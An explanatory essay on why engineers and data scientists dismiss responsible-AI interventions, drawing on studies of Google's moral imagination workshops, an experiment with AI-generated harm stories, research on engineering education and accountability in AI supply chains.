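# Why engineers dismiss ethics interventions, and how ethics facilitators earn their trust

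## Who brings ethics to software teams, and in what form

An ethics intervention is any organised attempt to make a team consider the ethics of its work. Companies that build AI usually call these efforts responsible AI (RAI), which covers the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability of AI systems. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) report in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that most technology companies took up RAI actively around 2018. It is aimed at practitioners, the engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers who make the products. Many of them dismiss it as irrelevant to their work, and some resent it as an attack.

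Companies aim these efforts at teams because teams make many of the decisions. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, describe large technology firms as networks of largely autonomous groups, which often frame a problem and develop a solution before any executive sees a recommendation. The law gives these groups limited guidance, because regulation lags behind the technology and the rules that do exist are worded so generally that engineers have to work out how they apply to their own product.

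### Five forms of intervention

The common forms differ in how much they demand of a team and in who holds power over the product.

| Form | Who runs it | What the team does | Can it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A central compliance or RAI office | Members take courses as individuals | No |
| Checklist or template | The team, using a form that an RAI office or outside researchers designed | Writes down intended uses, benefits, risks and remedies | Not by itself, though reviewers may rely on it |
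| Ethics review | A central office, committee or launch forum | Submits the project, answers questions, makes changes | Yes, where the company gives reviewers that authority |
| Facilitated workshop | Ethics facilitators | Spends a day or two examining its own project | No |
| Ethicist in the team | A researcher or adviser who works beside the team | Talks through its decisions as it makes them | No |

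Training reaches the most people. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that 99% of employees completed the company's general conduct course, which gives responsible AI a prominent place. The company also introduced separate learning paths for different roles in 2026. However, the individuals a course trains make design decisions as a team. Lange and colleagues point out that an engineer persuaded by a course still has to persuade coworkers, often without a shared vocabulary or much confidence in handling the conversation. A norm can persist even after people privately stop supporting it, because each person assumes the others still do.

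Checklists and templates tie ethics more closely to a particular product. The most common type is the impact assessment. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* lists several, including a Microsoft template for reviews before deployment.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a process in which a team sets out the system's intended use and benefits, evaluates the risks and plans how to reduce them. A finished form has no authority of its own, but it gains some when a company makes it compulsory. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which organisations had turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists backed by internal audits.

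In an ethics review, people outside the team examine the project. At Microsoft, an AI system goes to a "Sensitive Uses" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of such uses and go through extra governance steps, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure to the OECD. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company handled more than 450 of these cases, along with nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. Microsoft describes much of the reviewers' work as guidance, while Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states explicitly that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Reviewers elsewhere may have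 less power. Deng and colleagues found that dedicated algorithm review boards remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to everyday development.

An ethicist in the team, by contrast, works inside its daily routine. The best-documented version is Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), which places a social scientist or humanities scholar in a laboratory for weeks or months to question researchers about their decisions as they make them. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* that STIR studies have recorded changes in what the researchers considered and did. Companies also have a related role of their own. Microsoft's responsible AI "champions" sit in product groups and help colleagues apply the company's standard, so they are closer to local experts on the rules than to outside questioners.

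Facilitated workshops use the outsider's questions but take only a day or two. The facilitator leads the discussion but has no say over whether the product launches, whereas a reviewer can demand changes or stop the project. A team can therefore admit a weakness to a facilitator and still decide for itself whether to launch, while admitting the same weakness to a reviewer may delay the launch. But the team can also hear a serious objection in a workshop and ship anyway. Practitioners do not always see the distinction between facilitators and reviewers, and some workshop participants have asked whether the facilitators would block them for what they said.

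Reviews also mostly come late, when much of the design is fixed, whereas Lange and colleagues aim their workshops at early stages such as ideation and prototyping. They present the workshops as a complement to review. In their experience, teams are better prepared for a review after a workshop, though they don't compare these teams with teams that skipped it.

### What has changed, and what lags

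Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore offers good evidence of how practitioners describe their work, but weak evidence of which interventions change it.

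Awareness of AI ethics has clearly grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, participants without a responsible AI role can explain why the subject matters. Some of the comparisons behind this trend are weak because they use different samples, taken years apart. A stronger comparison comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. In the later interviews, practitioners said that people around them now took AI ethics more seriously.

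Ethics work has also become a profession. Early studies describe motivated individuals who found a bias by chance or raised fairness in casual conversation with colleagues. Since 2023, researchers have found AI ethics specialists, dedicated fairness engineers and established testing procedures, and good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets.

Awareness, in the review's terms, means recognising that RAI exists and matters to the organisation. It is separate from having the skills to act on it, and from valuing it when a deadline is near. Here the findings are much less cheerful:

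- **Training.** More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people with RAI duties often lack the expertise. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant.
- **Organisational support.** More than 120 papers mention that companies put other AI development first, which leaves RAI work short of staff, time and money.
- **Fit with daily work.** In more than 100 papers, researchers found interventions too abstract to apply to a real development process.

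This literature has two gaps that matter for explaining dismissal. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, so they offer little evidence about teams building generative AI. Researchers have also probably heard least from the practitioners least interested in ethics, because people who already care about a subject are more likely to volunteer for research on it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) raises this problem for evaluations of RAI tools, which had not controlled for participants' prior motivation.

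### Inside a moral imagination workshop

The most detailed account of practitioners resisting an ethics intervention comes from a Google workshop programme named after moral imagination, the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that bring out new options or considerations. Two of the people behind it were Amanda McCroskery, who came from product strategy, and Ben Zevenbergen, who came from technology law. In a seminar notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they said technologists were generally eager to discuss ethics but lacked shared vocabulary, relevant frameworks, time and a place to do it.

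In a hypothetical example of the procedure, a team of twelve is building software that reads tenants' repair requests and ranks them by urgency for large landlords. Their product manager has heard about the workshop and asks for one. Nobody has ordered the team to take part.

A facilitator first holds an intake conversation with the product manager to gather material for the exercises. The conversation also lets the facilitator agree on aims, show some grasp of the technology, check that the team really wants the session, and learn how its members treat one another. In this case, the facilitator finds out that the model was trained on old dispatch records and that the lead engineer tends to settle arguments.

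The workshop opens with **Reflect**, in which team members say what good they think the product does, for whom, and which values they think they are building in. The repair team talks mostly about speed. A facilitator then reads out a technomoral scenario, a short story that places the team's technology in a future where its ethical effects are visible. Lange and colleagues set these stories five or ten years ahead and end them on a cliffhanger.

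The repair team's story is set in 2034, when most large landlords use the ranking. Tenants have learned which words push a request up the list. One family, writing politely in a second language, has reported damp for months, but its requests have stayed near the bottom. Their child is now in hospital, and the housing regulator has called a hearing for the next morning.

*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete script for a role-played hearing, which the team holds about a company that steers rain clouds towards a drought-stricken country. Six weeks after the launch, heavy rain has washed away topsoil there, and farmers in a neighbouring country are losing their honeybees. Participants play the farmers, environmental activists, journalists, a United Nations spokesperson and the company's engineers. Each group prepares an opening statement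 and questions for the others. The facilitator reads the story without judging anyone in it, keeps the hearing balanced and afterwards asks what mattered most to each party and what each was obliged to do.

At the repair team's hearing, a designer playing the tenants' association asks whether anyone tested the model on requests from people who write English as a second language. The engineer who trained it, playing the company, has no answer.

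In the **Articulate** stage, the team drops the roles and works through four questions: what values are at stake, whose interests the product affects, what responsibilities the team has, and what it is unsure about. Facilitators offer words such as "fairness" or "autonomy" when participants can't quite name an intuition. One engineer argues that faster dispatch helps every tenant. Another replies that a shorter average wait can hide the tenants who are still waiting. The facilitator questions both engineers without taking a side.

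The last phase, Action, turns the discussion into Responsibility Objectives, which are specific ethical commitments that the team writes into its usual planning documents. At Google these documents are often Objectives and Key Results, which state a team's goals and how it will measure them, or product requirements documents, which set out what a product must do. The repair team commits to scoring 200 pairs of requests, each describing the same fault in fluent and in halting English, and to reporting the gap in scores before the first pilot. The team could have gone further, because Lange and colleagues also want teams to ask whether they are solving the right problem and, in some cases, to drop an aim, which only the team can decide to do.

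After a workshop, the facilitators discuss among themselves what worked and, where possible, check later whether the team kept its commitments. They report that objectives written into planning documents tended to keep coming up in later project discussions, while workshops that ended in general talk had little noticeable effect. They did not collect this information systematically, and the teams that wrote firm objectives may have been more motivated from the start.

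### The Google programme as evidence

Between 2019 and 2025 the facilitators ran more than 70 of these workshops for about 1,000 participants. Lange and colleagues then reviewed the agendas, scenarios, draft objectives, facilitators' notes and debrief memos to find out when teams engaged and when they resisted. Lange also observed 10 workshops without taking part and interviewed the main facilitators and some of the participants.

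Lange and colleagues chose a varied, well-documented subset of workshops for close analysis. From these they extracted "critical incidents", moments when a team took up an ethical question, stalled, pushed back or passed the responsibility to someone else. They sorted the incidents by five dimensions of epistemic trust, which is how far practitioners consider an intervention, its facilitators and its content worth taking seriously. They then scanned the wider set of workshops for the same patterns and for cases that did not fit. From this they drew up a list of 24 ways a workshop can fail and nine design principles for avoiding them. They call both the list and the principles practitioner hypotheses.

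The evidence has four main limits. Teams volunteered, so those most hostile to ethics work are missing, and the findings may not carry over to compulsory sessions. All the teams worked at one company. The authors ran or helped run the programme, all of them worked for or with Google during the research, and three own stock in its parent company. Finally, nobody formally measured outcomes. In 2023 Lange and colleagues wrote that they were pursuing a study of the method's efficacy, but the 2026 paper reports no formal evaluation and makes no causal claim for any design choice.

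These limits weaken some findings more than others. Facilitators have little reason to invent their own failures, so their accounts of engineers getting annoyed or losing interest are fairly credible. People who had no choice about taking part are also unlikely to resist less than volunteers did. Facilitators' accounts of how they regained engineers' trust need more caution, because they were often judging their own efforts.

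## Why practitioners see no ethical issue in their own project

In the simplest kind of dismissal, a practitioner sees nothing in their project that matches their idea of responsible AI and concludes that the subject concerns other people's products. They may care about ethics in general, and may even be right about the project, since some software carries little risk. But practitioners often reach this conclusion without examining the project.

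Suppose a team's software ranks tenants' repair requests. Its engineers might agree with a company principle about treating people fairly, but they can't tell from it whether old dispatch records make acceptable training data. They might also note that the model receives no information about race or gender, and recall that the AI scandals in the news involved hiring and criminal justice. Each step is reasonable enough, but none of them leads the engineers to ask how the model scores a request in halting English.

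### Coaching that left the judgement unchanged

In the formative study for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nadia Nahar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University watched practitioners make this judgement in a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI (RAI) processes. The researchers had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on three meetings of its governance team, eight project meetings, and four working sessions between a governance member and a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance members and three data scientists, and talked informally with two developers. This produced about 22 hours of observation and more than 50 pages of notes.

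The governance team explained the purpose of the process, coached practitioners through training materials, monitored progress and answered questions. The templates came with step-by-step instructions, and the organisation brought in outside help, including the researchers.

The data scientists still did the minimum. One completed only the part of a system design template on tracing data sources, which helped with her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates after the fact, only to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they became compulsory. Even in project meetings that included the governance team, responsible AI came up just once, in passing.

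After several project meetings, the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, and he or she immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers don't show that the project had a hidden harm, so the answer may have been correct, but it came too quickly for the data scientist to have stopped to check.

The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers had to rely on notes because they could not record. They also missed informal conversations in which practitioners may have discussed ethics differently. Still, the case counts against the idea that practitioners dismiss RAI only because nobody has explained it to them, since these practitioners had explanations, instructions and a coach. Client deadlines also competed for their attention, but deadlines better explain why people postpone a concern than why they deny having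 one.

### Principles too general to settle a design choice

Many practitioners have less specific guidance than these data scientists had. The complaint that guidance is too abstract appears in more than 100 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, and several more specific mismatches underlie it.

In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, organisations struggled to apply guidelines published by major technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not map onto particular stages of building a system. Other tools fit only one stage. Fairness toolkits mostly evaluate a model's predictions, so they offer little to someone who is choosing a dataset, writing instructions for its labellers, or deciding what the model should predict. A practitioner doing that early work can correctly conclude that the toolkit has nothing for them, even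 though these choices affect everything that follows.

Ethical concerns also depend on the type of product. Standard fairness libraries are designed for classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "reject". A team building a conversational agent has other worries, including invented facts, toxic replies and emotional manipulation. A team building a recommender system may need to know how much exposure each seller gets, and whether the system's recommendations will distort its future training data. In finance, the law has its own definitions of discrimination and limits the collection of demographic data, which many fairness tests require.

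A count of papers can show how widespread a complaint is, but not how much of the dismissal it causes. Practitioners may also call a task "too abstract" because that sounds more acceptable than saying they don't want to do it. In the formative study, practitioners ignored material that broke the work into steps, which suggests that more detailed instructions won't be enough on their own.

Tailored alternatives remain uncommon. Deng and colleagues found only 19 papers that proposed an intervention for a particular application, industry or development stage. The tailoring may have to be extensive. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) argue that practitioners don't take up ethics tools because the tools feel external to their field. They took a catalogue of 106 existing methods and tools, removed those no longer available, and reorganised the rest by development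 stage. They published it on GitBook, a platform that software teams already use for documentation, and added a section on autonomous driving.

They then sent a survey to 40 autonomous driving companies and received nine responses, seven of them complete. Respondents found the tool relatable but wanted precise instructions and examples, and often described its language as high-level. Nine responses are too few to establish how most engineers would react. The complaint makes sense, though, because a single industry includes many kinds of work. An engineer who plans a car's route faces different ethical questions from one who prepares images of pedestrians.

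### A narrow idea of what counts

Nahar and colleagues suggest that the data scientist's quick denial stems from news coverage of AI bias, which has dealt mainly with gender and race. Practitioners, they think, have come to treat these as the whole subject, and overlook privacy, safety and bias against other groups when a project involves neither. The researchers did not test this explanation, but one participant in their later experiment reasoned similarly. The participant worked on code generation and thought its societal harms were very low. Their "cliché example" of an ethical problem was software that predicts reoffending across races, which they said had nothing to do with generating code.

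Practitioners compare their own project with famous cases of AI harm, correctly see no resemblance, and stop looking for ethical issues. Those cases are good evidence that AI can cause harm, but they are a poor guide to what form the harm will take in an unrelated product.

The review by Deng and colleagues also suggests that practitioners more readily recognise issues that somebody has already named for them. In studies from 2019 to 2022, practitioners mainly raised privacy, which data protection laws had made familiar, and they usually saw it as an issue for software in general. Privacy ranked first in four surveys that compared RAI concerns, but the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. Concerns also differ by country. In a 2023 comparison, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more optimistic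 and expected it to reduce income gaps between regions.

A person's profession can narrow their view in the same way. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field has an ethical purpose, so indifference is unlikely to explain what they overlook. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that institutions and professions influence which concerns people recognise as ethical. For example, investigative work draws attention to detection and evidence, while protection work draws it to safety and care.

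They also argue that ethical questions often take the form of technical ones. Suppose a developer must choose which features of an online advertisement count as signs of trafficking. Earlier research they cite found that supposed signs in escort advertisements also occur in consensual sex work, and that proposed signs of labour trafficking occur in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. The choice of features affects who comes under suspicion, but the developer may treat it as a data quality problem, work on it for weeks and still report that the project raises no ethical issue.

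Fourteen interviews can show how this happens but not how often, and a field with such an explicit moral purpose differs from most software development. But something similar appears in ordinary engineering teams. Lange and colleagues (2023) observe that engineers at Google are used to criticising and trading off values such as simplicity, efficiency and scalability, but have much less practice with social values.

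### An experiment with stories about the practitioner's own system

If practitioners compare their product with a few famous cases and find no resemblance, an unfamiliar case set inside their own product should be harder to dismiss. Nahar and colleagues built a tool to produce such cases, which they call "sticky" stories after *Made to Stick*, a book about what makes ideas memorable. In one example, where the harm has nothing to do with race or gender, maintenance software postpones repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The one employee who depends on the lift complains, but the system marks the problem as low priority, and the lift eventually breaks down and traps him for hours.

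The tool starts with a description of the practitioner's system and its users. It then follows eight steps, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o language model:

1. It takes a fixed list of harms, such as unequal access to opportunities.
2. It lists people the system could affect, including unexpected ones. For a film recommender, these might be producers as well as viewers.
3. It adds possible demographic details for each of them.
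4. It writes a story for each combination of harm and affected person.
5. It rewrites the stories, using the first versions as examples of what to avoid, so that they become less predictable.
6. It groups similar stories together and samples from the smallest groups.
7. It makes the stories more concrete and severe, with a second model checking the result.
8. It selects the two stories with the most severe harm.

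For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write harm stories of about the same length from a single plain instruction. These stories were also about the practitioner's own system.

The researchers wanted non-champions, practitioners with neither a formal RAI role nor a prior motivation to promote RAI, so they worded their advertisements around evaluating machine learning in general. From 291 responses, they removed unsuitable entries and people who expressed a high interest in RAI. They recruited 31 participants but lost the data from two when the tool failed. Five of the remaining 29 turned out to be champions.

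Each participant analysed a project of their own in a session of about an hour, thinking aloud while a researcher listened. They completed two tasks based on Microsoft's impact assessment template, identifying possible harms and remedies under a different fairness goal in each. One goal concerned how resources and opportunities are allocated, and the other concerned outputs that stereotype, demean or erase people. The order of the goals was random. Everyone did the first task without stories. In the second, participants saw either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones, and could ask for more.

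| Average per participant | Ordinary-story group | Sticky-story group |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Harm categories in first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New harm categories in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

With sticky stories, participants spent twice as long on the second task as the comparison group. They also added more than one new category of harm each, while the comparison group added roughly one for every three people.

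The paper's introduction states that participants with sticky stories spent "10 times more" time identifying harms. The averages don't support this. The sticky-story group took twice as long as the other group and about three times as long as it had taken on its own first task. The ratio exceeds ten only if one compares the groups' increases in time, which were 11.2 minutes for the sticky-story group and 0.8 minutes for the other. That ratio is 14, mainly because the comparison group's increase was close to zero. If that increase had been 0.1 minutes, the same 11.2-minute increase would have produced a ratio of 112.

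The difference in new harm categories also overstates the stories' effect. By chance, the sticky-story group had named fewer categories in the first task, so its members had more left to add. Across both tasks, they named an average of 2.19 categories, against 1.54 in the other group. That total is about 40% higher, whereas the number of new categories differed by a factor of more than four. The researchers adjusted statistically for performance on the first task and still found clear differences in time and in new categories. The stories probably did affect what participants did during the session, though less than the headline figures suggest.

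### What the extra minutes mean

Time is a weak proxy for engagement. People may take longer because they are confused or have more to read. One participant spent 31 minutes on five stories, three of which they had requested.

The transcripts offer some evidence that participants were thinking during the extra time. Of the 17 who expressed surprise or enthusiasm, 15 had seen sticky stories. The researchers observed skimming and uncritical copying only in the group given ordinary stories, where one person asked whether they could just paste in the most relevant story. Six participants had listed no harms in the first task. The five who then received sticky stories all added some, while the one who received ordinary stories left the section blank again.

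However, practitioners may have borrowed some of the new harms straight from the stories. The tool deliberately varies the harms and the people affected, which gives them more to borrow. Borrowed harms could still improve an impact assessment, but they don't show that practitioners have become better at finding harms themselves.

The experiment provides even less evidence about hostile practitioners. Only two participants openly rejected RAI, and both happened to receive sticky stories. One of them, the participant who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. After reading the stories, they called them possible but very implausible. They then conceded that a model could overfit to English and serve non-English codebases badly, and said they hadn't known that such problems fell under RAI. They changed their mind about what the term covers, which fits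 the idea that a narrow definition had caused the dismissal. But since no resister received ordinary stories, nobody can tell whether the sticky ones were necessary.

Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the change between one person's two tasks. Comparisons between the groups are safer because both followed the same order. The sample was small, and a researcher was present throughout, which may have made participants more thorough than they would be in their usual work.

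After two months, the researchers emailed all 29 participants to check for lasting effects, according to the later conference version of *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. Nine replied. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection and adopting stricter labelling standards. Of the other three, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, one had made no changes and one had plans for the future. People who have made changes are more likely to answer such an email, so the replies reveal little about the 20 who didn't respond.

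### Why relevance alone is not enough

Greater relevance does not seem to explain the sticky stories' effect, since the ordinary stories were rated slightly more relevant. Before the experiment, Nahar and colleagues generated 120 stories of each kind for 15 sample applications and had GPT-4o judge them. It rated 98% of the ordinary stories as relevant, compared with 89% of the sticky ones, some of which were so dramatic that they were hard to relate to. The sticky stories did better on the other qualities, including surprise (78%, compared with 35%) and concreteness (100%, compared with 2%). The participants might have judged the stories differently from the model. A researcher who rated a further 30 stories mostly agreed with it about relevance, surprise and concreteness, but less so about severity.

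Both groups read about their own systems, yet many in the ordinary-story group skimmed. A story about a practitioner's own product removes the objection that ethics concerns somebody else's, but the practitioner may still see nothing to investigate if the harm is vague or predictable. The experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from those of concreteness and severity, because the sticky stories differed from the ordinary ones in all three.

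Extreme stories also have drawbacks. According to the conference version, practitioners may grow numb to them, and vivid events can obscure subtle, cumulative harms. A team that learns to look for disasters could end up with another narrow idea of what counts as an ethical problem. It might take a trapped employee seriously but overlook tenants who each wait two days longer for every repair.

### Fitting a workshop to the team

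Unlike a written story, a facilitator can adjust to a team's reactions. Lange and colleagues found that Google's workshops still lost their connection to the participants' work in several ways, even though the teams had volunteered.

One reason was that discussions of fairness or autonomy, especially in early workshops, stayed abstract and never addressed a technical choice. Participants who had previously taken corporate ethics training or studied philosophy often doubted that any philosophical approach was relevant to their job. The facilitators responded by tying each concept to an example from the project, much as the repair team's objective expressed fairness as a comparison of scores.

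Scenarios also fit badly when facilitators learned too little during intake, relied on a generic story or set it too far in the future. A more distant future leaves room for the technology to change society but makes the product harder to recognise. Experienced participants met oversimplified dilemmas with blank stares, and people couldn't contribute when the dilemmas were too complex.

In interviews about the programme, tailoring the scenario stood out as the biggest influence on a workshop's success. Nobody tested this by giving comparable teams a generic scenario, and the experiment with sticky stories didn't test it either, because both of its story types concerned the participant's own system. The view is plausible and widely shared, but neither study measures how much tailoring adds.

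Other workshops drifted into personal values. In several sessions, participants reflected on their own lives in the opening exercises, and the discussion never returned to the technology. Participants then questioned how this related to their professional responsibilities. As a remedy, Lange and colleagues propose repeatedly redirecting the discussion to what the product does.

In one workshop, the facilitators regained participants' engagement by dropping their agenda. The team was in the middle of a major change to its software architecture, and participants described the planned exercises as a rigid checklist that missed what they were struggling with. As the discussion grew more superficial, the facilitators stopped and asked which technical challenge concerned the team most. The answers revealed that the team had been avoiding a conflict between scaling the system and fairness. The group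 spent the rest of the session on this conflict, and the team then committed to revised Responsibility Objectives for its next development cycle. It is unclear from the account whether the team carried them out.

The wording of the question may have helped. The data scientist in the formative study reported no RAI concerns when researchers asked about them, but a fairness problem came up when facilitators asked the Google team about a technical worry. These are two anecdotes from different organisations, and the Google team already knew it was attending an ethics workshop. Still, they fit Do-Ngoc and Carmel's argument that people can encounter an ethical problem as a technical one.

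Asking team members about their worries can only uncover problems that someone in the room has noticed. If no engineer on the repair team has ever thought about tenants who write in halting English, nobody will mention them. The facilitator would then need to tell a well-chosen story or bring in a tenant.

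## Why practitioners treat ethics as someone else's responsibility

A practitioner can accept that a product raises an ethical issue and still think the issue is someone else's responsibility. On the hypothetical repair team, an engineer might agree that the ranking could harm tenants who write in halting English, then add that fairness is a matter for the product manager, the lawyers or the landlords who buy the software. A more vivid story won't help much, because this engineer already believes the harm is possible. Lange and colleagues recorded this reaction in some of Google's workshops, where participants made remarks such as "that's a policy decision" and "legal would need to weigh in". Other participants asked what would happen if users chose to accept the terms.

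### Three months of listening for ethics

In *Ethics as a rare bird* (2019), Lee, Gans and colleagues wanted to learn how engineers make ethical decisions during ordinary work. They chose a university laboratory with about 70 members that worked mainly on materials and mechanical engineering and had many medical projects. They planned to observe the lab's decisions and understand them before trying to improve them.

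One researcher visited for two or three hours every day in the first week, and then once a week at varying times. She also attended scheduled meetings and training. Over three months, she recorded 19 activities, from seminars to chance conversations.

People in the lab discussed their work almost every day, and anyone within earshot could join in, but the researcher never heard a discussion about ethics. One morning, for example, the professor in charge went to get coffee and asked a student in passing how work was going. The student opened a file, and people from nearby desks soon gathered round the screen to discuss what the results meant.

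Some projects gave people plenty of reason to discuss ethics. One team was developing a device that exchanges signals with the nervous system. Its members knew they would have to test it on people, but they talked instead about how to explain it to the doctors they worked with. When another group presented an idea for gene editing, the audience asked many questions, but none about ethical responsibility or social effects.

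In Lee and colleagues' study, the observer heard a great deal of technical discussion on her weekly visits to the lab, so the absence of ethical discussion is hard to attribute to chance. That absence doesn't prove that nobody in the lab thought about ethics. Lee and colleagues compare ethical discussion to a rare, shy bird, and the observer may have missed it in private conversations or in the two work areas where safety rules limited her access.

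### What prompting brought out

Because observation had failed, Lee and colleagues interviewed 15 volunteers once each, using four questions borrowed from STIR's embedded researchers. They asked what the volunteers were doing, why, how else they could do it, and who might be affected. Everyone could describe their project in detail, but most gave no alternative way of doing it or said there wasn't one. When asked who might be affected, they mostly named researchers, funders, companies and customers.

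Lee and colleagues write that none of the engineers mentioned ethical considerations, but their summary of the answers includes two that touch on ethics. One interviewee saw few alternatives because of ethical limits on implanting devices in the body, and another said that engineers and the funding organisation shared responsibility. Lee and colleagues credit only one person with raising ethics unprompted, a business associate who was helping to found a company. He wanted a culture in which managers' decisions no longer put engineers in uncomfortable situations.

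The researchers then invited six of the lab's best-connected members to an hour-long discussion. A facilitator presented results from a survey of the lab and asked for reactions, without giving his own opinion. This time the participants discussed ethics as intensely as they usually discussed technical problems. But they argued that engineers can't be held responsible for the consequences of a design, because they work to a fixed set of metrics and see only the information they need for their own part. They held managers responsible instead, because managers make the final decision. They also thought that anyone who works for a company implicitly approves of its aims, so choosing whether to work there may be the only ethical decision that matters.

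Lee and colleagues call their success modest. The engineers did talk about ethics when prompted, so they were not simply indifferent. But they stayed vague in the interviews and expressed only a narrow view of responsibility in the discussion. Neither the interviews nor the discussion showed how they handle ethical questions that come up in projects, which is what the researchers had set out to study.

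The survey may also have influenced the discussion, since three of its five substantive statements about engineers' responsibility gave reasons why engineers are *not* responsible. The participants' main argument, that engineers don't see the full picture inside their organisation, wasn't among these statements, so they probably raised it themselves. It is an odd argument from these six people, who all led teams. They seem to have been describing engineers in general more than their own position.

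*Engineering Ethics as an Expert-Guided and Socially-Situated Activity* (Grohman, Gans and colleagues, 2020) reports similar views more widely. In discussions in five university laboratories, participants commonly said that social implications were "mostly up to the managers". The two papers overlap and come from the same project, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

### What engineers learn about their job

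Lee and colleagues suspect that engineers don't notice occasions for ethical discussion because their training never made it a habit. They draw on the sociologist Erin Cech's research on how students' views change during an engineering degree. Her 2014 study, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, followed 326 students at four American institutions from their first year until 18 months after graduation. More than half attended MIT.

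The students rated how important three things were to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. A fourth measure, social consciousness, combined questions about personal values such as improving society and helping people in need. In an interview for the National Society of Professional Engineers' *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), Cech says all four declined significantly.

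The earlier paper *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010) reports the size of the decline among 245 students who entered the same four institutions in 2003.

| Importance to a successful career (1 to 5) | First year | Third year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |

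Students' ratings of ethical responsibilities hardly changed and were still above 4 in their third year. Their interest in how people would use what they build, and in the consequences, fell far more. An engineer with these views could sincerely value ethics and still think that finding out what happens to tenants is somebody else's job.

Cech attributes the decline to a "culture of disengagement" that treats public welfare as marginal to real engineering. Three beliefs support it. The first is that engineers can and should keep social and political questions out of technical work. The second is that technical skills are separate from social ones and more valuable. The third is that people succeed or fail on merit, which makes social disadvantage seem outside an engineer's concern.

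The decline is better established than its cause. Cech had no comparison group of students in other subjects, so some of the decline may be common to all undergraduates over three years. In the 2014 data, students who said their programme stressed ethical and social issues later expressed more concern for public welfare, but students who care about these issues may be more likely to notice them in a course. In the 2010 analysis, the programme's perceived emphasis, together with gender and school, explained only about 4% of the variation in how much students' career beliefs had shifted.

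The later paper *Disengaging or Disappearing* raises another possibility, that engineering is losing its most socially motivated students. That could change who ends up in the profession, but it can't explain the 2010 figures, because Cech included only students who stayed in engineering.

Professional codes may add to the problem. Grohman and colleagues point out that the NSPE code tells engineers to work only in areas of their competence. Since most engineers have little training in ethics, a conscientious one could conclude that ethical judgement is a job for someone better qualified. The researchers suggest this explanation but did not test it.

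### How modular work divides responsibility

Education is only part of the explanation, because the way companies organise software work also gives engineers a reason to treat ethics as someone else's responsibility. Developers build large systems out of modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. An engineer who adds a translation module to a product needs to know only what to send it and what it returns. Without this division, large systems would be unmanageable. But Widder (2023) argues in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that the division also splits up the knowledge anyone would need to feel responsible for a harm.

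Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many acknowledged possible harms but expected someone earlier or later in the supply chain to deal with them.

One practitioner assembled machine translation software from existing components and published demonstrations of its performance. He said his team didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it came from an open-source project. As for his own work, he thought people cared about performance figures such as speed, and he doubted that anyone would try to show that the output was biased. He expected the next engineer to know about bias already, and he held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible.

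Yet he had chosen the framework and could have checked it for problems. If the client assumes that the specialists have already dealt with bias, nobody will look for it. Widder and Nafus read his remarks as statements of fact rather than excuses. He had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be of much use to ethics research.

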